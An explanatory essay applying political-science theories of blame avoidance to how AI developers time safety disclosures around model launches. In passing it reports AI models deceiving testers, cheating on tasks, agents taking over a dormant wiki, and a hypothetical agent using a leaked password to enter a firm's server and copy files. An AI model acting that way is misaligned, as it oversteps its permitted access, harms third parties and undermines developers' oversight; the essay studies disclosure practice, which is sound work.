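# Blame avoidance and attention shifting as a model of how AI developers time safety disclosures around product launches

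## Safety disclosures, product launches and the question of timing

Blame avoidance is conduct meant to prevent, reduce or deflect blame for a loss or failure. Political scientists have studied it in officeholders since the 1980s. One form is attention shifting, which means drawing public attention away from bad news by choosing when it appears or by making other news. A ministry that publishes a damning audit on the last afternoon before a holiday is a typical case.

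Large AI models sometimes deceive testers, cheat on tasks or break into computer systems that nobody meant them to reach, which is bad news for the companies that build them. These companies also launch new models several times a year. A launch is a form of credit claiming, which means seeking approval for something welcome and is the opposite of blame avoidance. When a failure becomes public within days of a launch, people reasonably wonder whether someone chose the date deliberately. Sometimes someone may have, but a company that launches and discloses often will also produce such coincidences by chance, and a disclosure can be late for honest reasons.

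### What developers disclose, and who picks the date

A safety disclosure is any public statement by a developer about a danger, failure or misbehaviour of its models. The most regular kind is the system card, or model card, which covers a model's tests, risks and safeguards and usually appears at launch. System cards also describe what the model can do, as Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains, so one document contains both good and bad news. The developer chooses the launch date, and that sets the date of the card. This practice is now partly a legal duty in California, where the state's law on the largest models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a transparency report before or at deployment. A system card counts as such a report.

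An incident disclosure concerns one particular event, and no launch fixes its date, so the developer mostly decides when to publish. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, described the procedure that OpenAI adopted in September 2026. Any employee may flag a case, the safety and alignment teams review it, and staff who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI committed to publishing within six business days when a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 when it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer. The procedure is voluntary. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, made the same point in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), calling the process internal but a step in the right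 direction.

Outsiders can determine when a developer discloses a safety problem. On September 4, 2026, a group of researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written thousands of posts on a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The date of that acknowledgement is very weak evidence of OpenAI's preferences about timing, because the researchers' publication determined it.

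A confidential report to a regulator is not strictly a safety disclosure, since it is not public. This section includes such reports because a developer can meet a legal duty by filing one without telling the public. California law gives developers 15 days from discovery to report what it defines as a critical safety incident. They file through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

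Research papers are the type of safety disclosure with the loosest timing. Authors and their employer publish when the work seems finished or when a conference deadline falls. For years OpenAI published most of its findings on misalignment (roughly, a model's pursuit of aims or use of means that its developers did not intend) in such papers. In September 2026 the company said publicly that it had treated the subject "largely as a research question", according to SiliconANGLE.

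How a developer classifies an event can therefore determine when it is disclosed, before anyone considers the timing. By OpenAI's account, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, went through security incident response and became public the next day. OpenAI treated the wiki episode as research, which had no disclosure deadline. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. The distinction matters for timing because an incident affects someone on a particular day, while a property can wait for the next paper or system card.

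Companies listed on US stock exchanges also describe AI risks in their securities filings, but these filings add few disclosure dates. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings.

### Four meanings of "timing"

People who argue about the timing of a disclosure may be arguing about different quantities.

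One measure is the disclosure lag, the time between a developer learning of an event and telling the public. Outsiders often know when the event happened but not when the developer learned of it. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI published on September 16, 2026 dated from the previous October, as Fried and Sabin reported, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents all six as behaviour observed in the last six months. If both statements hold, months went by before anyone at OpenAI noticed, and the lag is much shorter than the gap between the event and the post. A developer that does not look for failures has no lag to measure, so judging developers by their lag would reward them for not looking. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, similarly warn that pressure to publish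 could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely.

"Timing" can also mean position, which is whether the disclosure comes before or after a launch, and by how many days. Counting disclosures near a launch requires a launch window, a fixed number of days on either side of the launch. Position is independent of lag, the time between discovery and disclosure. A disclosure 40 days after discovery may come two days before a launch or two days after it. The order of good and bad news can also matter when no product is launched. thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* quotes OpenAI's statement about an internal model that had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI had announced the mathematical result about two months before it disclosed that the model had shown unwanted behaviour in internal use.

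A disclosure can also appear inside a launch document, where the date is fixed but the page, heading and wording can vary. A failure may get its own chapter in a system card or one sentence in an appendix. OpenAI said that the wiki activity had looked to it like more of the misalignment already described in, among other places, its safety notes for GPT-5.6. Someone who looked only at dates would record such a passage as bad news released on launch day, and would not learn whether anyone had tried to hide it.

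The last meaning of timing is the amount of competing news. News dumping is the release of bad news when other events or a holiday will keep coverage low. A developer's own launch can take up coverage that reporters might have given to the failure, but it also draws their attention to the company. Another company's launch might distract them better. A disclosure can therefore be far from any of the developer's own launches and still come out on a very convenient day, which only a measure of that day's news would detect.

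### The hypothesis

A falsifiable version of the blame-avoidance hypothesis is that when developers can choose the date of a safety disclosure, they release bad news more often in the seven days starting with a model launch than in the seven days before it. The difference must also be larger than routine, investigation time, the protection of third parties, legal deadlines and chance would produce.

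The reasoning is that people react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, a tendency called negativity bias, and that reviewers and customers form their view of a product at launch. A failure disclosed the week before would harm that view more than one disclosed the week after, when they have largely made their first judgement.

Counting only disclosures whose date the developer was free to choose excludes much of the record. It rules out system cards, whose date follows from the launch, and disclosures forced by a journalist or an outside researcher. The seven-day window is a convention, and a researcher could use ten days instead if they said so before counting. They also need to specify in advance whether they expect disclosures before, during or after the launch, because a developer trying to avoid blame has other options. It could publish a month early, so that the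 story is stale by launch day, or place the disclosure deep inside the system card on the day itself. If early, simultaneous and late disclosures all counted as support, no timing could count against the hypothesis.

It also covers only the failures that become public. An incident the developer keeps to itself has no disclosure date and is missing from every count, although silence may be the most common form of blame avoidance. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which coded 18 incidents of AI systems departing from their rules, warns that its sample is also limited to incidents that were disclosed.

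### Five rival explanations

Routine is probably the most powerful explanation for the timing of safety disclosures. Developers publish system cards on launch days, so a large share of all safety findings becomes public then. Charnock and colleagues point out that when reporting follows the release cycle, uses of a model inside the company that aren't linked to a particular release may go unreported. Routine can also delay an incident report if the people responsible for it are also writing the system card and finish the card first.

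Investigating a failure takes time, and a company that publishes on the first day may publish something false. Developers test a model heavily in the weeks before they release it, so they should find many of its failures then. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, all six of OpenAI's September cases had surfaced during training or evaluation. If the investigation then takes a few weeks, the disclosures will come after the launch even if nobody chose the date. An excess of disclosures just after launches is therefore weaker evidence of blame avoidance than it looks.

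Protecting affected third parties is a long-standing reason for delaying disclosure in computer security. If a model finds a vulnerability in someone's software, publishing it before it is fixed shows attackers what to exploit. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* commits its staff to report such vulnerabilities privately to the vendor or maintainer and to avoid public trackers by default. This is a good reason for delay, but it is also easy to invoke, and it no longer applies once the third party has fixed the vulnerability.

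Legal deadlines can make a developer report sooner, and legal duties can require it to hold back details. But the main incident deadlines for AI developers, in California and in the European Union's code of practice, are for reports to officials, so they explain the date of a public post only when a developer decides to tell the public at the same time.

In a year with many launches and disclosures, chance alone will probably produce at least one disclosure whose timing looks suspicious. If a developer launches something every 30 days and scatters its disclosures at random, any one disclosure has a 10% probability (3 days in 30) of falling on a launch day or one of the two days after it. Over ten disclosures, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With a launch only every 90 days, it is still about 29%.

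### An invented incident

In a hypothetical case, a developer learns on day 0 that an agent, during a test, used a leaked password to enter a small software firm's server and copied some files. Nobody was hurt. The developer launches a new model on day 38 and publishes a post about the break-in on day 40.

| Explanation | How it accounts for day 40 | Extra fact that would support it |
|---|---|---|
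| Blame avoidance | The post was ready earlier, and managers held it until reviewers had judged the new model | A finished draft from day 25, with a message asking staff to wait until the launch coverage is over |
| Routine | The staff who write incident posts were busy with the system card until day 38, or the developer posts on a fixed schedule | Earlier posts kept to the same schedule in months without a launch |
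| Investigation time | Engineers needed until day 39 to establish what the agent had copied | Dated logs and drafts in which the main findings still change in the last week |
| Protection of third parties | The software firm needed until day 39 to close the hole | Emails in which the firm asks for the delay and then confirms the repair |
| Legal deadline | A duty required publication by day 40, or forbade it earlier | The text of the duty and the day on which its clock began |
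| Chance | Nothing connected the two dates | The developer had fixed day 40 before it settled the launch date |

Some rows fit less well than others even without the extra facts. California's 15-day deadline had passed long before, and a break-in without injury or vast damage would probably not have triggered it. Forty days is about 28 business days, far more than the six or 12 that OpenAI set itself for simple cases, so a developer with similar rules would have to show that the case was complex. The involvement of a third party supports that claim.

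Much also depends on which model the agent ran on. If it was the model that went on sale on day 38, the system card published that day was the obvious place to report the incident, and the developer would have to explain why customers learned of it two days later. If it was an older model, the incident's absence from the card means little.

Each explanation can also account for part of the delay. Suppose the investigation ended on day 24, the firm fixed the vulnerability on day 31, and it disclosed the problem on day 40. Only the last nine days then bear on the hypothesis, and drafting and legal review might account for most of those. A critic who cites "forty days of silence" would be including 31 days that have innocent explanations, and a developer that answers "we were investigating" would be explaining only the first 24.

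The most telling evidence, such as drafts and internal messages, is held by the company and becomes public only through leaks and lawsuits, if at all. The affected firm is a more accessible source, since it knows when the developer first contacted it and whether anyone asked for a delay. Even that contact can come late. When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode in September 2026, it was still notifying parties that its models had affected in lesser ways. If an incident is serious enough to fall under California's law, a state office holds a report that could help to establish day 0, but the annual summaries required from January 2027 will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

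## Weaver's account of why politicians avoid blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the American political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986) introduced the argument that negativity bias makes officeholders put avoiding blame first. Most officeholders, Weaver wrote, seek "not to maximize the credit they receive but to minimize blame". Into the 1980s, most scholars of the US Congress had instead thought that members kept their seats chiefly by claiming credit for benefits to their voters, as David Mayhew had argued in 1974.

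### Three motives

Weaver compared credit claiming and blame avoidance with a third motive, pursuing what politicians themselves consider good policy. If the army no longer needs one of its bases, a legislator who cares most about good policy votes to close it. One who wants credit announces the savings from closing it, or keeps it open and announces the jobs. One who fears blame arranges for somebody else to decide.

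Outsiders often can't tell these motives apart, because a legislator might vote for a pension increase out of any of them. But the motives should lead legislators to treat their own discretion differently. Legislators who want credit should guard their power to raise pensions, since every increase is something to announce before an election. Yet in 1972 the US Congress linked Social Security, the state pension, to prices, so that later increases would come automatically. Blame avoidance can explain why politicians give up a power that would have earned them credit, since they no longer have to answer for an amount they don't set.

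Researchers mostly infer politicians' desire to avoid blame from their conduct. The research note *On credit and blame* notes that analysts often cite credit claiming and blame avoidance as motives, though nobody understands either very well. Anyone who attributes blame avoidance to a company has the same problem.

### From negativity bias to blame avoidance

Weaver starts from voters' negativity bias, which means that a policy that does more good than harm can still lose a politician votes. Because a politician who loses office can't pursue any other goal, avoiding blame has to come first.

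Suppose a policy gives 60 of 100 voters a gain of 1 each and the other 40 a loss of 1 each, for a net gain of 20. If voters feel losses twice as strongly as gains, the winners feel a total gain of 60 and the losers a total loss of 80, so voters as a group feel a net loss of 20. If each unit of felt gain or loss has a 10% chance of changing a voter's vote, the politician can expect to win six votes and lose eight, even though most voters gained from the policy.

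If voters weigh a loss λ times as much as an equal gain, a policy gains a politician more support than it loses only when the share of voters who benefit exceeds λ/(1+λ). With λ = 2, that threshold is two-thirds.

The example also shows when blame avoidance should dominate. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* (Twight, 1991) summarises the choice as depending on the costs and benefits the politician perceives for constituents. If one group stands to lose a lot, Weaver expected blame avoidance even when another group stands to gain a lot. Large benefits with small costs favour credit claiming, and when little is at stake for anyone, politicians can follow their own idea of good policy. Weaver also considered the politician's dislike of risk, the number of competing parties or candidates, and the desire for re-election, so a senator about to retire has much less to fear from blame.

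### The evidence for negativity bias

The double weight in the example is realistic as an average. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh 1.955 times as much as gains, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The estimates come from economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields, so they don't measure how people vote.

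In the 1986 article, "negativity bias" covers two tendencies that Weaver later separated in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013). People are more sensitive to losses than to equal gains (loss aversion), and they pay more attention to negative information. The second tendency complicates any theory about timing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports this pattern in its title, and if it holds for AI news, a failure disclosed on launch day may be shared more than the launch itself. Negativity bias would then both motivate a company to bury bad news under a launch and make that harder to do.

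Evidence from elections is much weaker. Weaver could cite studies such as Howard Bloom and Douglas Price's 1975 article, which found that American voters punished the president's party for recessions without rewarding it equally for prosperity. But Park (2019), in *Punishing without rewards*, looked for the same asymmetry in surveys from 122 elections in 42 democracies between 1996 and 2016 and found little support for it. The asymmetry appeared inconsistently, in some groups of voters and with some economic indicators. Park concluded that researchers can still safely assume a linear relationship, in which a good economy helps a government about as much as a bad one hurts it.

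This is a serious problem for Weaver's first premise, but it may not refute it. Voters may treat a general downturn differently from a loss they can blame on one decision, such as the closure of their hospital. Politicians may also avoid blame because they believe in the asymmetry, whether or not it exists. Both replies are plausible, but the second especially makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory would no longer depend on what voters do.

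### The eight strategies

Weaver listed eight strategies for avoiding blame. Few of them imply anything about dates.

Agenda limitation means keeping a choice that would draw blame from coming up. Nobody can attack the details of a pension cut that the government never proposes. A government using this strategy can be expected to stay silent, perhaps until after the next election, but the strategy doesn't imply a particular day for an announcement. The equivalent for an AI developer is never disclosing an incident.

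If the choice does come up, politicians can redefine the issue by looking for a version of the policy that spreads the losses or makes them hard to see. For example, they can recast a pension cut as a technical change to the inflation formula. This implies nothing about timing in politics, but in a company the label can affect timing a good deal, as it did when OpenAI treated the wiki episode as research.

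"Throwing good money after bad" means spending resources to prevent or delay a loss to constituents. A government might subsidise a failing shipyard for another three years, for example. Under this strategy, we would expect politicians to postpone losses, preferably until after an election. A developer could do something similar by quietly compensating a firm that its agent had harmed, giving the firm less reason to complain publicly.

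Passing the buck means making somebody else take the painful decision. In 2013 Weaver gave the example of the commissions that chose which US military bases to close. Congress could only accept or reject each list as a whole. A related device is an automatic rule that makes cuts years after the vote, when voters are less likely to connect them with the legislators who adopted it. Politicians can also suspend such rules, so a fairly good prediction is that they will weaken the rules before elections, as Weaver noted Swedish and German politicians did with automatic pension cuts. OpenAI's commitment to publish simple cases within six business days resembles such a rule. If the company met the deadline in quiet months and missed it before launches, that would be much better evidence of blame avoidance than a single awkwardly timed publication.

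People look for a scapegoat after they have been blamed, so the timing depends on their accusers. Politicians blame their predecessors, and companies blame suppliers or customers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which examined responses recorded for 48 AI incidents, found blame shifting after an algorithm for predicting sepsis had a far higher error rate in a hospital than advertised. Blame is easy to shift with AI products because one company often builds the model while another decides how to use it.

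Jumping on the bandwagon means abandoning an unpopular position for the popular one. A politician who does this has to wait until it is clear which side is winning, then switch quickly. Cautious politicians are therefore likely to switch soon after the first few do. Similarly, if one AI developer wins praise for disclosing its incidents, rivals may follow within weeks, regardless of their own launch schedules.

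Circling the wagons means spreading the blame over so many people that no one person can be singled out. In politics, the leaders of both parties might negotiate a budget in private and then defend it together. This predicts that AI developers will act simultaneously. Several that had found the same flaw could, for instance, announce it on the same morning, though they might also do so for good security reasons.

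In the last strategy, "stop me before I kill again", politicians limit their own opportunities to claim credit. Legislators who think deficits are harmful but don't dare to vote against popular spending may support a law that caps spending for everyone. They have to accept the limit before the temptation arrives. A developer does something comparable if it promises in advance not to launch a model that fails certain tests, because managers would find the launch hard to refuse once the model was ready.

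Weaver's list of strategies does not include releasing bad news on a day when people are looking elsewhere, although that tactic fits within Christopher Hood's later classification. Weaver's account therefore explains a possible motive behind the launch-window hypothesis but little else. The assumption that a launch is the moment to protect needs another source.

### When credit claiming turns into blame avoidance

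Twight offered a theory of timing and rejected the idea that either credit or blame is always the stronger motive. In this theory, which motive is stronger depends on how hard it is for the public to learn about a harm and organise against it. Officeholders can make that harder, for example by giving laws misleading names or concealing costs.

While few people know that an industry is causing harm, politicians openly claim credit for helping it. As specialists learn more about the harm, politicians keep helping the industry but speak mainly to those who benefit. They begin to avoid blame once they can no longer deceive the general public, and later do so on a full scale. Twight applied the theory to asbestos. Some people had known of its dangers since at least the mid-1930s, yet the US government mainly promoted the industry well into the 1970s.

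One long case gives the prediction modest support, but the prediction is useful because it differs from the launch-window one. On Twight's account, a developer should start managing blame when it expects outsiders to find out, whether or not it is launching a product that week. OpenAI's acknowledgement of the wiki episode fits this, although almost any company would have responded once the researchers had published.

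### From voters to a company's audiences

A company's closest equivalent to an electorate is its customers, who are numerous and have little power individually. But customers can cancel at any time, without waiting for an election as voters must. A politician whose support falls from 51% to 49% may lose office, whereas a company that loses 2% of its customers loses perhaps 2% of its revenue. Weaver's point that survival comes before all other goals therefore applies fully to companies only when a failure threatens their existence or their permission to operate.

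Customers also seem to weigh losses less heavily than the usual figure suggests. Healthcare Economist (2024) compares the estimate by Brown and colleagues with two earlier meta-analyses, one of 33 studies of consumers' brand choices and one of 17 studies of financial lotteries. Using these loss weights in the example of 60 winners and 40 losers changes the result considerably.

| Basis of the estimate | Weight of a loss | Felt result for 60 winners and 40 losers |
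|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 1992 | 2.25 | −30 |
| Mean found by Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | −18.2 |
| Brand choice, enhanced model | 1.73 | −9.2 |
| Brand choice, base model | 1.49 | +0.4 |
| Financial lotteries | 1.31 | +7.6 |

The sign changes at a weight of 1.5, almost exactly the lower of the two figures for brands. At that lower figure, a company that disappointed 40 people to please 60 would come out about even. The brand studies are only a rough guide, however, because choosing between products differs from reacting to news that a company's model broke into a server.

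Investors are the second audience, and if their choices resemble those in the lottery studies, they are the least like Weaver's voters. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) reviews research on share prices after cyber incidents. One study found a lasting shortfall of 3.5% over a year relative to expected returns, while another found a significant fall only on the day after the announcement. These studies show that disclosing bad news can lower a company's share price, but they don't compare it with equally good news, so they can't show that investors weigh losses more heavily. Developers whose shares don't trade publicly also have no daily share price to protect.

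Regulators may fit the model better than anyone else, because they have their own blame to avoid. An official can expect an inquiry for letting a dangerous product through and no reward for letting a safe one through. But disclosing an incident on a quiet news day does not hide it from an official who has already read a confidential report about it.

Staff are another audience, and some of them know of a failure from the first day. They can object, resign or talk to a journalist. A developer worried about its staff therefore has reason to disclose early, before someone else does, rather than wait until after a launch. How strongly staff weigh a safety failure against a successful product is unknown and probably varies by team.

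### Whose fault is it?

Weaver's model also depends on voters knowing whom to blame. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested something close to this in two experiments with Americans recruited online. In the first, 720 participants read about an assistant at work, described as either a chatbot or a person. The assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind or, in the control groups, downloaded ordinary software. The bad behaviour lowered participants' moral opinion of the assistant and of similar assistants, with no significant difference between chatbots and people.

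The second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs or all humans. The human's misconduct no longer affected opinions of humans in general, but the AI's misconduct still affected opinions of AIs in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as similar to one another.

If so, a developer that discloses a failure shares the damage with its rivals, which weakens the motive to avoid blame, or at least spreads it across the industry. The experiments measured opinions of AI systems, though, and didn't ask participants to choose between companies. People may well be angry at the developer rather than the software. Manoli and colleagues cite a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 participants judged risky decisions by a person, a corporation or an AI. When the decision caused harm, participants blamed the AI least.

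Customers can tell two AI companies apart when a dispute names them, and in one case blame reached one of the companies within a day. On Friday, February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work, effectively replacing its competitor Anthropic, which had fallen out with the government. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday to Saturday. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store grew by 775% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The cause was a business decision rather than a safety failure, and the percentages don't show how many customers left for good.

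### The objection from competition

The same weekend supports the strongest objection to using Weaver's model for companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude took first place in Apple's store. Anthropic had lost a contract worth up to $200 million but gained a great deal of credit. A politician with a safe majority has little use for more votes, but a company can profit from every extra customer, and a growing market has many to win. Suppose a launch attracts 50 new customers and a disclosed failure drives away 10. Even if the company counts each lost customer twice, its gains exceed its losses by 50 to 20. Such a company should care more about credit than about blame, the reverse of what Weaver found in politicians.

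One reply is that competition also produces blame. In 2013 Weaver described parties that attack each other because negative messages work, and a company has a similar interest in publicising a rival's failure. But if the public sees AIs as similar, attacking a rival's safety record could damage the attacker too.

A better reply is that a company has reason to delay disclosure even if credit matters more. If disclosing the failure a week before the launch would put off 10 of the 50 new customers, and disclosing it a week afterwards would lose only three, waiting saves seven customers. The more a launch is worth, the more the company can save by waiting. The objection therefore does not refute the launch-window hypothesis, but the hypothesis no longer depends on negativity bias. A company that weighed gains and losses equally would also wait, so an excess of disclosures after launches would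 not confirm Weaver's psychological explanation, even if investigation time could not account for the excess.

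## Hood's three kinds of blame-avoidance strategy and whether they work

Most of Weaver's eight strategies concern what a government decides rather than what it announces or when. Christopher Hood brought announcements into the theory. *The Blame Game* (Hood, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of strategy: presentational strategies change what people hear about a failure, agency strategies change who answers for it, and policy strategies change what the organisation does in the first place.

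### Harm plus responsibility

Hood, Jennings and Copeland, in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, define blame as perceived avoidable harm combined with perceived responsibility at a given moment. Blame requires both, so few people blame a minister for a lack of rain, even when the drought does great harm. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, give late and expensive government projects as a case where perceived responsibility is missing. The loss is visible to everybody, but so many agencies and contractors took part that outsiders can't tell who caused it.

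Since both parts are perceptions, an organisation can reduce blame without reducing any harm. If a developer's agent breaks into a small firm's server and copies some files, the developer can deny the harm by arguing that the files were worthless. It can also deny that the harm was avoidable by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, or shift responsibility to the customer who deployed the agent by arguing that the customer had set it up badly.

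People trying to escape blame may also make an event seem long past, on the assumption that old offences offend less (Hansson 2016, *Blame Avoidance in Government Communication*). This gives a developer a reason to wait that is unrelated to competing news. Once a new model is on sale, the developer can say that the failure belonged to the old one. That may well be true and useful to customers, even though it became true only because the developer waited.

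### Presentational strategies

Hansson, drawing on Hood's book, describes four main variants of presentational strategy. Officeholders can try to win the argument by denying that there is a problem or by offering an excuse or justification. They can try to end the affair with an early apology, or they can change the subject. They can also keep a low profile by restricting information, staying silent ("lying doggo") or using threats or favours behind the scenes to influence what the media report.

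Real cases mix these variants. In November 1997 Tony Blair's government exempted Formula 1 from a ban on tobacco advertising. A week later the Labour Party admitted that the head of Formula 1, Bernie Ecclestone, had given it £1 million. According to the diaries of Blair's communications chief, Alastair Campbell, which Hood and colleagues cite, Blair wanted to ignore the outcry and Campbell wanted to answer it. Campbell prevailed, and on November 16 Blair apologised on television for how the government had handled the exemption but denied any impropriety. Blair therefore moved from favouring a low profile to drawing a line, which he combined with a partial denial.

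The counterpart for an AI developer is a statement about an incident. The developer might write that the model acted during a test, that engineers stopped it within an hour and that no customer lost data. In Hood's terms, this is a partial denial of the problem. It may also be accurate, and customers who fear for their data need to hear it quickly. Readers can't tell from the wording whether it is accurate. The server logs and the account of the firm whose server the agent entered are better evidence.

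### Agency strategies

Agency strategies shift responsibility to somebody else before anything goes wrong. An organisation can delegate a task, reorganise so that the responsible office no longer exists, share the work with partners, or leave it to the market. Hinterleitner and Sager mention that officials who decide on early parole for potentially dangerous criminals often rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions. If a released prisoner commits another crime, the official can point to the experts.

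An outside evaluator who tests a model before its launch could serve a developer in the same way. If the model later does harm, the developer can reply that independent experts had examined it. If the model reaches a real system during the test, the developer can point out that somebody else was running it. But developers also have good reasons to hire outsiders, who may have skills the developer lacks and are freer to report a bad result. The terms of the contract are therefore better evidence of the developer's motive than the decision to hire an evaluator. An evaluator with plenty of time, full access and the right to publish offers little protection from blame, because it can release embarrassing findings whenever it chooses.

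AI developers can also blame the AI system, a scapegoat that politicians lack. Killoran and Park (2026) warn in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in *PNAS*, that institutions may say "the algorithm made the decision" and so hide the people who designed and deployed it. Their main case is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth by families of deceased patients. The families allege that the company used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that human reviewers made every coverage decision, using the algorithm only as a guide. This defence attributes the decisions to people rather than the algorithm, so a company doesn't always gain by blaming the software.

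Killoran and Park argue that an AI system can't bear moral responsibility. They still don't want people to stop blaming AI systems, because the complaints show where the people and institutions around the system failed. They sort the complaints into ignorance ("I don't know how it works"), diminished control ("I couldn't change what it decided") and condemnation ("it should never allow that to happen"). They base this taxonomy on earlier research and do not test it in the article.

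It does suggest when a delay for investigation would help a developer. If people mainly ask how an agent got into a server, three weeks of log analysis can help the developer give them a better answer. The same work won't change people's minds if they mainly think that no company should release an agent capable of this.

### Policy strategies

Policy strategies change the work itself so that it attracts less blame. An organisation can follow written rules so closely that no individual seems to have decided anything (protocolisation), do what every comparable organisation does (herding), leave the risk with its clients (individualisation), or stop providing the risky service (abstinence).

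A developer's written safety framework resembles protocolisation. It sets tests and thresholds that determine whether a model may go on sale. If the model then causes harm, managers can say that they followed the framework and, if rivals have adopted similar thresholds, that everyone does it this way. But the framework also binds managers in advance, like the spending caps in Weaver's account, which people who care only about safety would also want.

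Withholding a model is abstinence, in Hood's terms. The innocent reading is particularly strong here, because keeping a dangerous model off the market prevents harm even if the developer does it purely to protect its reputation. The motive matters more if the developer announces the decision, since it can then claim credit for restraint when the model was perhaps just too expensive to run.

Partly for this reason, Hood does not treat blame avoidance as bad in itself in *The Blame Game*. Blaming can help establish who is responsible for what, and some ways of avoiding blame are better for the public than others. Hood's test, as quoted by Hansson, is whether a strategy draws citizens into serious argument and makes clear where fault lies. Trying to win the argument mostly passes because critics can check a denial, while changing the subject and keeping a low profile fail.

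### The place of timing

Choosing a day for bad news is a presentational strategy. Hansson quotes Hood on finding "good times to bury bad news", such as big sports events and public holidays, as a way of changing the subject. A product launch could serve the same purpose if it dominated technology news. Waiting until a week after the launch is closer to keeping a low profile, because the developer says nothing in the meantime.

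Disclosing a failure on launch day affects the public differently from disclosing it later. Customers who miss a launch-day disclosure can still find it before buying, but if the disclosure comes ten days later, those who buy in launch week have no chance to read it first.

Hood's list is a weak guide to disclosure dates, though, because it has a label for every possible date. Disclosing a failure long before a launch, with an apology, counts as drawing a line. Disclosing it on launch day counts as changing the subject, and disclosing it afterwards or never counts as keeping a low profile. A prediction about which dates to expect has to come from elsewhere, such as the launch-window hypothesis.

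### Foxes and lions

Hinterleitner and Sager add a distinction between anticipatory and reactive blame avoidance. Anticipatory blame avoidance happens before the public is angry, and aims to keep a potentially blameworthy event off the agenda or to prepare in case it gets there. Reactive blame avoidance happens in public, after the accusations have begun. They compare the first to Machiavelli's fox, which recognises traps, and the second to his lion, which frightens off wolves.

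They describe the two as consecutive stages, each with a probability. An event becomes a public issue with probability *p*. If it does, the officeholder suffers consequences, such as dismissal or a damaged reputation, with probability *q*. The overall risk is *p* × *q*. The fox works on *p* and the lion on *q*, although the fox can also help the lion, for example by delegating a task early so that somebody else is available to blame.

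Timing a disclosure to fit a launch schedule would be anticipatory, because the developer acts before outsiders know there is anything to disclose. Developers normally set the schedule itself for commercial reasons. Moving a launch forward to push an existing scandal out of the news would be reactive.

Timing a disclosure does not fit perfectly into Hinterleitner and Sager's scheme, because it is a presentational strategy used early, and they assign mainly agency and policy strategies to the anticipatory stage and presentational ones to the reactive stage. Hinterleitner (2020), in *Blame Games in the Political Sphere*, helps resolve this mismatch. Governments can choose when to announce a loss that they impose on purpose, such as a pension cut, while controversies usually take them by surprise. An AI incident also surprises the developer at first, but until an outsider finds out, the developer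 can plan the announcement much as a government plans that of a pension cut.

Avoiding blame in advance usually means giving up a chance to claim credit. A government that hides a reform can't boast of it if voters turn out to like it, and a developer that keeps a failure quiet gets no praise for candour or a quick repair. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect officeholders to focus their efforts on the events that carry the most blame. If the same holds for developers, disclosures of serious failures should follow launches more often than disclosures of trivial ones. Serious failures also take longer to investigate, so the comparison is only fair between failures of similar complexity.

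Motives are hard to infer from conduct at any stage, and anticipatory blame avoidance leaves little conduct to observe. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that officeholders can benefit from existing structures as well as ones they built to avoid blame. A launch schedule may be one of these existing structures, since it can keep attention off a disclosure even if nobody at the company thought of using it that way.

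### Four scandals, day by day

The evidence for the reactive stage is much better. Hood and colleagues studied four heads of government accused of personal misconduct: Bill Clinton over the affair with Monica Lewinsky, Blair over the Formula 1 donation, the Irish prime minister Bertie Ahern over payments from business people, and the former Canadian prime minister Jean Chrétien over government advertising contracts. They collected 2,036 articles, drawn from four or five national newspapers for each scandal. They scored each article from 0 (neutral) to 5 (the harshest blame) and combined the scores into a daily total. They also identified 106 responses by the leaders or their staff.

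Officeholders tended to respond when the press was hostile. Allowing for the previous day's score, the blame score was 8.9 points higher on days with a response than on other days. The average score over the four scandals was just under 2. This supports the idea that blame forces people to speak, though a response is also news and can generate hostile articles the same day.

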